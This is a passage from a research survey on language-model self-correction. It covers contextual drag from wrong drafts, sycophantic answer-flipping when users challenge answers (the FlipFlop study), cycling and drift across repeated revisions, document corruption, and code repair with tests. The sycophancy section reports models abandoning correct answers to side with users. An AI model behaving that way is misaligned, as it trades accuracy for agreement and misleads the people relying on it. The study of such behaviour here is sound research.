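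Cheng and colleagues then looked only at attempts in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. The Nemotron models largely recovered their no-draft accuracy and sometimes exceeded it, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. On AIME 2024 problems, it scored 51.9% with no draft, 17.5% with a wrong draft, and 28.5% in the attempts where it had recognised the error. These percentages cover different mixes of problems, but a model is probably more likely to recognise errors on problems it finds easier, so looking only at these attempts should have made recovery more likely.

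This result may also help explain why deleting the error worked better than Li's hints. Even accurate information about an error may not be enough while the faulty solution remains in the context.

GPT-OSS-20B also got worse in an ordinary refinement loop. Cheng and colleagues ran 16 chains in which the model received its own previous output, right or wrong, and tried again. Average accuracy declined gradually from round to round. Self-consistency with the same model improved steadily as the number of answers grew, so the model could do better on these problems than its revisions suggested.

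### Partial remedies for contextual drag

Cleaning the draft before the model uses it recovers some of the lost accuracy. Cheng and colleagues tried two methods. In one, the model revised the draft. In the other, called filtering here, it planned a solution without seeing the draft, then kept only the steps of the draft that seemed correct and useful. On GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B scored 26.7% with a wrong draft under a comparable prompt, 33.3% after revising the draft and 43.7% after filtering it, compared with 47.0% with no draft. Filtering was more consistent across models, perhaps because the draft couldn't influence the plan. Both methods at least double the computation.

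Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on about 80,000 examples to reuse correct drafts and to start over after finding a mistake. When given a wrong draft, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. The trained model was also worse at using correct drafts.

Discarding the draft and sampling a new answer avoids contextual drag completely and takes less compute than cleaning the draft, but it also loses whatever the draft got right. Showing a model its earlier attempt is worthwhile only if the useful parts help more than the errors hurt, and for most of these models, a wrong draft did more harm than good.

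### Pressure from the request

Asking a model to reconsider can also cause harm. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured this in the FlipFlop experiment. A model answered a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question, and a simulated user then challenged the answer whether it was right or wrong, so the challenge carried no information about the correct answer. The experiment included 67,640 conversations with ten models from 2023, on seven tasks that ranged from science questions to legal contracts.

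The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. The wording made a large difference.

| Challenge | Answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 points |
| The user claims a doctorate in linguistics and disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 points |
| The user's teacher said that the answer is wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 points |
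| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 points |

Expressing disagreement reduced accuracy nearly three times as much as asking a neutral question. Laban and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. Neutral questions also reduced accuracy, so disagreement explains only part of the effect.

Models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, which suggests that they could identify doubtful answers to some extent. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because its initial answers were right 88.4% of the time on average, so there were far more right answers to change than wrong ones to correct.

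The direction of the changes suggests that the models often did not reconsider the question. On a task about whether a summary agrees with its source, eight of the ten models changed more answers from "consistent" to "inconsistent" than the reverse. Laban and colleagues suggest the models were being cautious. The experiment also left little room for reasoning, since it limited each reply to 200 tokens and half of the first answers had ten words or fewer.

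Training can reduce the effect. Laban and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions mixed with conversations in which half of the challenged answers were right and half were wrong. This cut its average loss from 9.5 points to 3.8, although it still lost 12.9 points on the hardest tasks and challenges. The model also almost stopped apologising, down from about 61% of conversations. A model that never changed its answer would lose no points on this test, so a small loss isn't enough to show good judgement.

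*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) found that asking ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models to correct themselves made their intermediate and final answers unstable, even on simple factual questions. On more complex tasks, the request led to errors that resembled human cognitive biases. Repeating the original question after the request reduced the problem, as did training on a few examples. Repetition might help because it puts the question last, if models otherwise give too much weight to the request to review and too little to the question.

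### Which causes newer models still show

None of these experiments includes the leading models of late 2026. The most recent evidence concerns contextual drag, which is much weaker in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro than in the open models. GPT-5 lost about six points on two of the four sets of competition problems, lost less than one point on the third, and gained about one on the fourth. Even in the largest set, which has only 21 problems, six points is just over one problem. The Gemini figures are even less certain because the paper reports identical results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2025.

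This test may also understate the problem for strong models. The drafts came from weaker models, whose mistakes may be easy for GPT-5 to reject, and it usually solved these problems anyway. A fairer test would use problems that GPT-5 often gets wrong, with its own failed attempts as drafts.

The blind spot probably matters less for models that reason at length before answering. Tsui found little or no blind spot in open reasoning models, and in some the effect was slightly reversed. Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% on errors in its own reply with its reasoning mode off, and 89.4% with it on. Direct tests of commercial models are scarce because researchers can't write the beginning of the reply for most of these models. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, is the newest commercial model in Tsui's results.

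Disagreements between Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini suggest that good models still had difficulty locating the exact error in 2025, although some solutions may have no single clear point where they go wrong. The evidence on pressure from the request is the oldest. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 already resisted this pressure much better than most other models in 2023. However, the recent study of 29 open-weight models found that instructions to switch answers still did more harm than good, so the wording of a revision prompt remains a plausible cause of failure.

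## What happens over long chains of revision

Most of the experiments described so far stop after one to five rounds. Over longer chains, a text can stop changing, alternate between a few versions, or move steadily away from the original. The instruction strongly affects which of these happens. A text that has stopped changing may still be wrong.

### Measuring change between versions

The usual measure of change is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1. Changing "The drug is now safe" to "The drug is not safe" reverses the meaning but takes only one substitution in 20 characters, for a distance of 0.05. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning can have a much larger distance.

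A text is an exact fixed point if another round of revision returns it unchanged, and an approximate one if further rounds make only very small changes. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* defines "very small" as a normalized edit distance below 0.02 and a change in word count below 3%, for two rounds in a row. In a text of 1,500 characters, this allows up to 29 character edits per round, enough to alter a figure or delete a "not".

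Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a cycle. If a model changes A to B and then B back to A, each step looks like a revision, but the text ends up where it started.

| Pattern | Distance from the previous version | Distance from the version two rounds back | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Levels off |
| Two-step cycle | Stays well above zero | Falls towards zero | Alternates between two values |
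| Steady drift | Stays above zero | Larger still | Keeps growing |

Drift in meaning requires a different measure. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, use an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. If $V(1)$ is the vector of the first answer and $V(t)$ that of the answer at turn $t$, then

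$$\text{drift}(t) = 1 - \frac{V(1)\cdot V(t)}{\|V(1)\|\,\|V(t)\|}$$

This is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Replacing $V(1)$ with $V(t-1)$ gives the change in meaning from one turn to the next, which the paper calls volatility.

### Texts that settle

Scientific abstracts settle quickly under repeated revision. In July 2026, *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* reported an experiment in which GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference ten times each. Each request included the title of the abstract's paper, the current version and the same prompt, but no earlier versions. The prompt asked for clearer and more concise writing that preserved every claim and number.

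| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that came back unchanged at least once | 100% | 94% |
| Average rounds until this first happened | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Abstracts that reached an approximate fixed point | 100% | 100% |
| Average rounds until this first happened | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Abstracts unchanged in the tenth round | 92% | 56% |
| Average distance in the tenth round | 0.0003 | 0.0055 |

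At the default temperature, 47 abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 28 were unchanged in the tenth round. The other 19 had started changing again. Four abstracts did the same at temperature 0. That would be impossible if the same input always produced the same output, so some randomness evidently remained at that setting. A model that returns a text unchanged is likely to do so again, but it might still edit the text on the next request.

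The researchers fitted a curve to $\Delta_t$, the average distance between version $t$ and the next one, counting the original as version 0:

$$\Delta_t \approx Ae^{-kt} + c$$

At the default temperature, $A$ is 0.0585, $k$ is 0.923 and $c$ is 0.0070. The first term represents editing that fades over time, and $c$ represents small changes that continue indefinitely. Since $e^{-0.923}$ is about 0.40, the fading part shrinks to about 40% of its previous size each round. For a 1,500-character abstract, the curve gives about 98 character edits in the first round, then 45, 24 and 16, eventually leveling off at about ten per round.

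The curve accounts for 99% of the variation in the average distances, but a curve with three adjustable parameters will closely fit almost any series that drops fast and then flattens. The researchers treat the fit as a description of the data and don't claim that the model is minimising anything.

Each abstract also settled close to its own starting point. The fitted distances for all ten rounds add up to about 0.17, so even if no edit undid an earlier one, the average final version would differ from its original by at most about 17% of its characters. The researchers describe the process as relaxation towards a style the model prefers. To show that this style attracts texts, they would need to start from several different drafts of the same abstract and check whether the drafts became more alike. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), which studies chains of models that each rewrite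 the previous one's output, defines an attractor in this stricter sense, as a form that texts approach from a broad range of starting points.

The prompt probably helped the abstracts settle, because it told the model to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. A smaller run at temperature 0 used 15 abstracts from 2020, before conference authors had chatbots to polish their writing. These also settled, after 3.0 rounds on average, although the first revision changed them slightly more than the 2025 abstracts (0.076 compared with 0.059).

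Code takes longer to settle. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files (reorganise the code without changing what it does) for five rounds. The model ran at temperature 0, with no history of earlier rounds, under the prompt "Refactor this code for improved readability." The files came from an educational collection that already followed good practice, but the model left only 45% of lines unchanged in the first round. That share rose to 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four. By the end, the typical file had gone from about three methods (named blocks of code) to six and lost most of its inline comments.

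This experiment did start from different drafts of the same text. Peitek and colleagues made two altered copies of every file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments, and refactored them separately. They conclude that all three versions converge on a similar form, but their similarity scores support this only weakly. Similarity between the original and the copy without comments fell from 0.98 to about 0.87. Similarity between the original and the copy with meaningless names rose only from 0.85 to 0.87. The score also covers only lines that were altered between two versions, leaving out insertions and deletions.

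All three versions started with the same number of lines and methods, and ended with about 73 lines of code and six methods. This shows that the model changed each version in similar ways, but not that it removed the differences between them. Spot checks are better evidence of a shared standard, because the model usually replaced meaningless names with ones that fit the code's purpose.

### Texts that cycle

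A model that must change the text every time can't settle on a final version. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The models fell into a two-step cycle, alternating between two phrasings instead of continuing to find new ones. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster "a safeguard to prevent" something in round 7, changed this to "a protection to stop" in round 8, and returned to "a safeguard to prevent" in round 9.

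Wang and colleagues measure the cycle by comparing each version $T_i$ with the one two rounds earlier. They average the normalised edit distance $d$ over all rounds from the third onwards and subtract the result from 1:

$$\tau = 1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \geq 3}\, d(T_{i-2}, T_i)$$

GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on English sentences, so its paraphrases differed from those two rounds earlier by an average of 17%. Llama 3 70B had a weaker cycle, at 0.60. A text that had stopped changing would score 1, so a high score alone doesn't prove that a cycle exists. The evidence for the cycle is that neighbouring versions differed more than versions two rounds apart.

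A two-step cycle arises when each of two wordings is the most likely rewording of the other, because a model that sees only the current version will keep switching between them. In a further experiment, the model also received the previous version and had to write something different from both. This produced a three-step cycle, as this explanation predicts, because the nearest familiar wording still available was the one from three rounds earlier.

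The pattern persisted when the researchers alternated between four models or four prompts. It also persisted as they raised the temperature, until the output became nonsense. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round hardly weakened it, while swapping words around weakened it more. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered the score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67.

Polishing a paragraph also produced a cycle, with a score of 0.86. This seems to conflict with the result for GPT-5.5's abstracts, which settled. The two experiments used different models, and the permission to leave good sentences alone may also explain the difference. Back-and-forth translation scored 0.87, but it alternates between two languages by design, so its score shows only that the text in each language had nearly settled.

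Peitek and colleagues found similar behaviour in code. When their prompt also asked GPT-5.1 to pay special attention to names, it kept changing them. In the original files, renames still affected about 20% of all lines in late rounds, while other kinds of change had almost stopped after the first round. There is rarely one best name, and the model had no history of earlier rounds, so it could restore a name it had just replaced without detecting the reversal. When asked to focus on comments, the model mostly made one large round of changes and then much smaller ones.

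Whether a loop appears to cycle also depends on the measure. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) classifies loops as contractive (settling), oscillatory (cycling) or exploratory (never settling). With the same model, repeated paraphrasing settled and repeated negation did not, but neither cycled. This is compatible with the two-step cycles because Tacheny compared meanings using embeddings. Two wordings of the same sentence have nearly the same embedding, so a model that switches between them appears to have settled.

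### Texts that drift or lose content

In September 2025, Javaji and colleagues compared vague and specific instructions over 12 turns, counting the first answer as turn one. Four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) each worked on 50 scientific ideas, 50 coding tasks and 50 hard mathematics problems. After the first turn, each model saw only its previous answer and an instruction, so it could lose track of the original task. The vague instructions were to improve the answer, make it better or refine it.

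For ideas, the results depended on both the model and the request. When told to make an idea "more novel and surprising", Claude ended with a drift of 0.73, while Llama reached 0.38. Llama mostly repeated itself. Less than 9% of the phrases in its last answer were new, although that answer was more than 16 times as long as its first. In the early turns, requests for novelty made ideas more original but less feasible. Requests for practicality brought Claude's ideas close to full marks for feasibility by turn eight.

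Code got worse quickly. In one condition, Claude's programs passed the tests on 90% of tasks at turn one and on almost none by turn four. When the requests were vague, its code grew to more than 40 times its original length. Javaji and colleagues blame over-engineering, which fits the growth in length. Missing context may also explain some of the failures. The first prompt could include surrounding code that the answer had to fit, but later prompts left it out, so a rewritten program could fail the tests simply because it used different names.

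Peitek and colleagues' results make this more plausible. They used a program to reverse the renaming before running the tests, then excluded superficial failures by hand, and their pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. The remaining failures mostly involved unusual inputs that a programmer could easily overlook, such as an empty list. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so test handling may account for only part of the gap between their results.

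In mathematics, accuracy rose late in the chain. Averaged over all requests, Claude improved from 32.4% to 45.2% and Llama from 6.9% to 40.5%. When asked to elaborate on each step, Claude finished at 76% and Llama at 82%. These results contrast sharply with the accuracy tests on intrinsic self-correction. They are hard to take at face value because the problems were rated above 7 out of 10 for difficulty, Llama is a small model, and it could no longer see the question unless its own answer repeated it. A Gemini model that was given the official solution graded all 12 answers together, and it may have scored long explanations too highly. Checking whether the final answers exactly match the official ones would show whether the gains are real.

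Javaji and colleagues describe a pattern of convergence, drift and collapse, in which a model settles on a plausible answer, moves away from it, and ends in an unproductive state. They describe collapse as repetition in idea generation, growing complexity in code, and confident defence of faulty logic in mathematics. The pattern fits their code results well, but it doesn't fit the late gains they report in mathematics.

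Loss of content is easier to measure when each edit has an exact reverse. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, 2026) gave 19 models pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. Each chain consisted of ten round trips, or 20 edits, on a real document from one of 52 professional fields. A separate scoring program for each field compared the result with the original. For a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowered the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms did not.

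| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3% | 11.4% | 10.0% |

The top three models lost an average of 25% of the content. Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. The losses slowed over time; if Gemini had lost the same share on every round trip as on the first, it would have ended at only about 72%. Giving four of the models tools to edit files and run code lowered their final scores by a further 6 points on average.

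These instructions required much deeper restructuring than a request to polish an abstract, so ordinary revision should do less damage per round. The experiment also included no critiques, and the models didn't choose their own changes, but it does show that small losses can accumulate even when every instruction is clear. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) applies a similar method to translation, repeatedly sending a document through several languages and back to the original one, and concludes that iterated generation distorts information.

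### Why a stable text can still be bad

Stability is not evidence that a text is true or useful, because it depends only on what the model does with the text. A wrong answer that the model always approves is an exact fixed point. The scores of GPT-5 Nano's documents hardly changed over the last few round trips, but by then the documents had lost about 90% of their content.

The abstract study therefore tested quality separately. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten abstracts from the temperature 0 runs, scoring each version from 1 to 5.

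| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Technical fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| First revision | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Tenth revision | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

For all ten abstracts, the judge picked the tenth revision as the best version. The judge had no part in the loop, so the score inflation seen when a model grades its own revisions is less of a concern. But this is one model's judgement of ten texts, and it may favour the style of other models. The perfect scores for fidelity are even weaker evidence. Laban and colleagues found that general similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, captured at most a quarter of the variation in scores from their specialised programs, so a judge of that kind could easily miss a changed claim.

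*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) reports a small experiment in which GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to improve their own answers over ten rounds on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In the half of the 144 chains that received no outside information, the average edit distance between versions fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly, so the models were settling on wrong answers as well as right ones.

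In the other half of the chains, the model received one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, in the third round. The distance between versions then rose from 0.148 to 0.190. DeVilling takes this as a sign that outside contact restores progress, but the rise doesn't show that the answers got better, because new information will almost always make a model change its text.

DeVilling claims more broadly that a model can't reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own output. The gains on SAT problems contradict this as a general rule. The settling was also only partial, with nine of the 24 GPT-4o-mini chains without outside information reaching a three-round average distance below 0.05. DeVilling acknowledges that the experiment covered only three small models and one kind of check, and that larger models might escape the effect or only delay it. DeVilling uses the results to argue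 for adding outside checks to self-correction rather than abandoning it.

Growing confidence is no better as evidence of quality. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested two small Llama-based models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, over several rounds of self-improvement. They took confidence from the probabilities that the model gave to its answers, sorted the answers into ten confidence bands, and calculated the expected calibration error:

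$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of answers in band $k$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and the two terms on the right are the band's accuracy and average confidence. If half of a model's answers have 90% confidence but are right 60% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 50% of the time, the error is 0.2.

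The error tended to grow over the rounds, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were less accurate than at the start. With basic prompting, Llama 2 became less accurate and more overconfident. In the reported results, rescaling the probabilities after the last round reduced the error most, although the paper's abstract recommends rescaling in every round. Results from two small models can't show how newer ones behave, but they are a reason not to end a loop just because the model's confidence has risen.

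### What decides the outcome

The instruction has the clearest effect on whether the text settles. GPT-5.5 settled under a prompt that let it leave good sentences alone, the paraphrasing models cycled when they had to produce new wording, and Claude drifted furthest when asked for novelty. The best-controlled comparison comes from Peitek and colleagues, who changed only the prompt they gave GPT-5.1. The same files nearly settled under a general request but kept changing under a request about names.

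Temperature mainly affects how much the text fluctuates once it has nearly settled. GPT-5.5's abstracts reached approximate fixed points at both temperature settings, but the final edits were about 18 times as large at the default. Raising the temperature did not break the paraphrase cycles.

The effect of showing a model its earlier versions is less certain. Without them, a model can unknowingly undo its own changes, which may be why names went back and forth in the refactoring experiment. But with them, a two-step paraphrase cycle became a three-step one, and errors in earlier drafts can also carry over into new ones. GPT-OSS-20B got steadily worse at mathematics when it saw only its own last attempt, so limiting the history to one draft doesn't prevent errors from carrying over. Running the same refinement prompt with and without earlier versions would separate these effects.

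A text can settle on a wrong answer even when the answer can be checked. Arithmetic answers can be checked, but DeVilling's models gained nothing from this because nobody told them the results of a check. A checkable answer makes it possible to detect that a stable text is wrong, and it may also help when the model can reliably do the checking itself. In the document experiment, 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code through all 20 edits, while most other fields suffered serious damage. Python's strict structure might make errors easier to avoid, though models have also seen a lot of Python in training.

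Most of these chains have between five and 20 steps, which is too few to rule out slower changes. GPT-4o's 101-round run in Stroganov's experiment is an exception. Its system prompt was still changing at the end, but without any detectable effect on the answers. Similarly, accuracy across a set of questions can level off while individual answers keep switching between right and wrong.

### Stopping rules

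The simplest stopping rule based on edit size is to end the loop once the distance between successive versions stays below a threshold for two rounds. With the limits from the study of abstracts, this rule would have stopped a typical default-temperature run after about four rounds instead of ten. Waiting for an exact repeat would take longer, and three of the 50 abstracts never produced one.

Such a rule saves computation when further rounds would do almost nothing, but it can't identify the best version. A program should therefore keep every version and compare them by some other means before returning one. For factual writing, the comparison should include checking names, figures and negations against the original, since any of these can change while the revision stays within a threshold of 0.02.

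A loop that cycles will never meet the threshold, so the program also needs to limit the number of rounds and compare each version with those from two or three rounds back. If an old version returns, more rounds under the same prompt are unlikely to help. DeVilling suggests flagging a loop when both the change in meaning and the share of new phrases fall below about 0.05 over three rounds, but these thresholds are starting points that still need testing.

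For tasks with right answers, the size of the edits is a poor guide to whether to stop or continue revising. Javaji and colleagues recommend restarting a coding attempt if no correct version appears in the first three or four turns. Applying that rule requires a way to test whether the code works.

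## Loops that use tests, tools and external scores

An outside check can show that a draft is already good enough, so the refinement loop stops before another revision makes it worse. This lowers the corruption rate in the two-rate formula. The check can also give the model information it didn't have, such as the value a program actually returned, which can raise the correction rate. Kamoi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that self-correction works on tasks where reliable external feedback is available. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because a computer can run a program and compare its output with the expected one.

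### Repairing a program from a failing test

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) divides program repair into four steps. Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Two tests check that the function returns 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2].

1. **Generation.** The model writes a function that sorts the list, halves its length, rounds down, and returns the item at that position, counting from zero.
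2. **Execution.** An interpreter runs both tests. The first passes. The second fails, with a message that gives the expected value, 2.5, and the returned value, 3.
3. **Feedback.** The model receives the task, the program and the message. It explains that a list of even length has two middle items and that the function returns only the higher one.
4. **Repair.** The model rewrites the function to average the two middle items when the length is even.

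The interpreter runs the tests again, both pass, and the loop ends. The first program was correct for every list of odd length, so a model that only reread the code could easily have approved it.

Like oracle labels, tests protect correct answers from revision. They are more realistic than oracle labels because a developer can state what a function should return for a few inputs before writing it.

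### Revision with and without running the code

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation*, published in August 2026, offers the cleanest comparison. Seven models wrote programs for three sets of Python problems, then revised each first program once with Self-Debug, which gave them the results of running it, and separately with Self-Refine, which relied on their own critique. Self-Debug raised accuracy in 16 of the 21 model and problem-set combinations and made no difference in the other five. Self-Refine lowered accuracy in 16 and raised it in four. The largest gain from Self-Debug was 9.57 points, and the largest loss from Self-Refine was 8.07.

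Both methods started from the same programs, so luck in the first draft can't explain the difference. Self-Debug rarely broke a correct program, while Self-Refine often broke more programs than it fixed. Self-Refine also added more tokens.

*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, presented at ICLR 2026, found the same problem on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. Critic models reported flaws in working programs, and the revising model then introduced real bugs. Using smaller, cheaper models as critics made this worse. It also raised the total cost, because the loops ran for more rounds.

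The damage can build up over many rounds. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026), two small models searched 800 C++ programs for bugs and fixed what they found, for up to 100 rounds, with no test results and no history of earlier rounds. The programs were human submissions to 20 competition problems, some correct and some incorrect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and fixed one supposed bug at a time at temperature 0, it broke an average of 29.3% of the correct programs and repaired 6.2% of the incorrect ones each round. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would settle at about 17%.

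Rewriting the whole file did less damage, breaking 16.5% of correct programs per round and repairing 4.0% of incorrect ones. But when the loop started with an incorrect program, whole-file rewriting repaired slightly more (10.1%) than it broke (7.3%).

Many of these loops ended in cycles in which the model kept adding and removing the same changes. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one, which a single test run could have told apart. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B that reflects whether the model treats a program as buggy. Shifting the activations away from "buggy" stopped all editing, which preserved every correct program but repaired no incorrect ones. The shift changed how readily the model edited but did not improve its choice of what to edit.

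Tests don't protect code from bad revisions if the model never sees the results. In *CodeChat-Eval*, Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a programming task followed by nine requests to change the code without changing what it does, such as removing comments or avoiding recursion. A program ran the tests after every turn but didn't show the models the results. The average pass rate fell from 82.2% to 53.9% on one set of problems and from 74.6% to 43.8% on the other.

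Every model's score fell. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, GPT-5 lost 20.3% of its initial score and Llama 3.1 8B lost 66.7%. A net loss of only 2.5% per turn is enough to produce GPT-5's result over nine turns. Requests to change the underlying method broke more than 20% of the programs that had worked until then, the most of any type of request. A loop that ran the tests after each turn and restored the last passing version would have prevented the decline, but it would have left some requests unfulfilled.

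### Reflexion's results

Reflexion reported some of the largest early gains from outside feedback, but the feedback differed greatly between tasks. On AlfWorld's household tasks, Shinn and colleagues report a gain of 22 percentage points over 12 trials, with the agent completing 130 of 134 tasks. The feedback came from the environment's responses and a hand-written rule that detected repetitive or overlong attempts. The comparison agent could also restart under the same rule but wrote no reflections, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

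On HotpotQA, the reported gain was 20 points. The agent tried again only when its answer did not exactly match the known answer, so this result shows what a model can do with an oracle label. On HumanEval, the gain was 11 points. An interpreter ran tests that the model had written, and the results varied with the quality of those tests.

| Problems | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Passing programs that were wrong | Failing programs that were right |
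|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16% | 59% |

MBPP is a collection of basic programming problems. The last two columns refer to the model's own tests. If 16% of the programs that pass are wrong, accuracy can't rise much above 84%, however long the loop runs. GPT-4 already scored 80.1% on MBPP in Python, which left little to gain. GPT-4's tests were about as unreliable in Rust, but its score there started lower and improved.

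Shinn and colleagues also tested the loop with parts removed on the 50 hardest Rust problems. Reflection without tests lowered accuracy from 60% to 52%, tests without reflection left it at 60%, and using both raised it to 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so this is weak evidence on its own, but the harm from revising without tests matches the 2026 results.

Reflexion failed on WebShop, where an agent must find and buy products on a simulated shopping site. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections weren't helpful. They suggest the task requires more varied searching than the loop produces.

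### How quickly repairs stop helping

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair a failing program from its error message. Scores rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on MBPP. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest final scores, with 96.3% on HumanEval and 93.8% on MBPP.

As with oracle labels, scores could not fall, because the loop used the same tests to determine when to stop and to compute the final score. Some repair attempts may also have given the model information missing from the first prompt, which contained no tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 LiveCodeBench problems at first and eight after repairs. Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to the required input and output format.

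Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, isolated the effect of missing information in OpenCodeInterpreter. The first repair raised the number of completed tasks by an average of 871% when the initial prompt left out the tests, but by only 4.6% when the prompt included them. The two versions behaved almost identically in later rounds. Most of the apparent benefit of repair in the first version therefore came from showing the model the tests that the initial prompt had left out.

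Kiecker and colleagues' wider experiment ran four tools and a simple chat loop for up to ten repairs, with Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The first three or four repairs produced most of the gains, and improvement nearly stopped soon after the fifth to seventh. The pattern depended more on the tool than on the model. When one tool translated programs between languages, Qwen3.5 started near 30% and Gemma-4 near 85%, but both levelled off at about the same score on held-out tests. They didn't repeat every configuration, so the curves are more reliable than the exact figures.

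*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) found a similar concentration of gains with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of Python and Java problems. The first repair produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. Among runs that never recovered, about 38% produced the same wrong program for ten attempts when the model received only a critique, and about 49% did so when it received the full history of earlier attempts.

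Keeping every failed attempt in the prompt didn't raise the recovery rate overall, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 points on the hardest set, competition problems from APPS. This resembles contextual drag and suggests that a full history can be harmful even when the loop has a reliable check.

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, improved steadily over repeated rounds of feedback, while models not specially trained to reason levelled off early.

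### Repair compared with fresh attempts

When a programming task has tests, a model can repair a failing solution, or it can generate new solutions from scratch and keep the first one that passes. Repair is worthwhile only if it does better than generating new solutions with the same amount of compute.

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues compared repairing programs with generating fresh ones on the same budget and found that repair often had little or no advantage. The best use of a fixed budget was to write many different first programs and repair each once. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten first programs with one repair each gave a pass rate 5% higher than the same total number of fresh programs. With two first programs and ten repairs each, the pass rate was 3% lower. Writing a wider range of first programs makes it more likely that at least one is close to a working solution.

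Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used a placebo to separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of another attempt. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models attempted 378 MBPP problems, with up to eight retries for each failure. On each retry, the model received either the original task alone, its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, the program with the actual test output, or the program and test output with an instruction to diagnose the failure first.

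| Model size | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | With a written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
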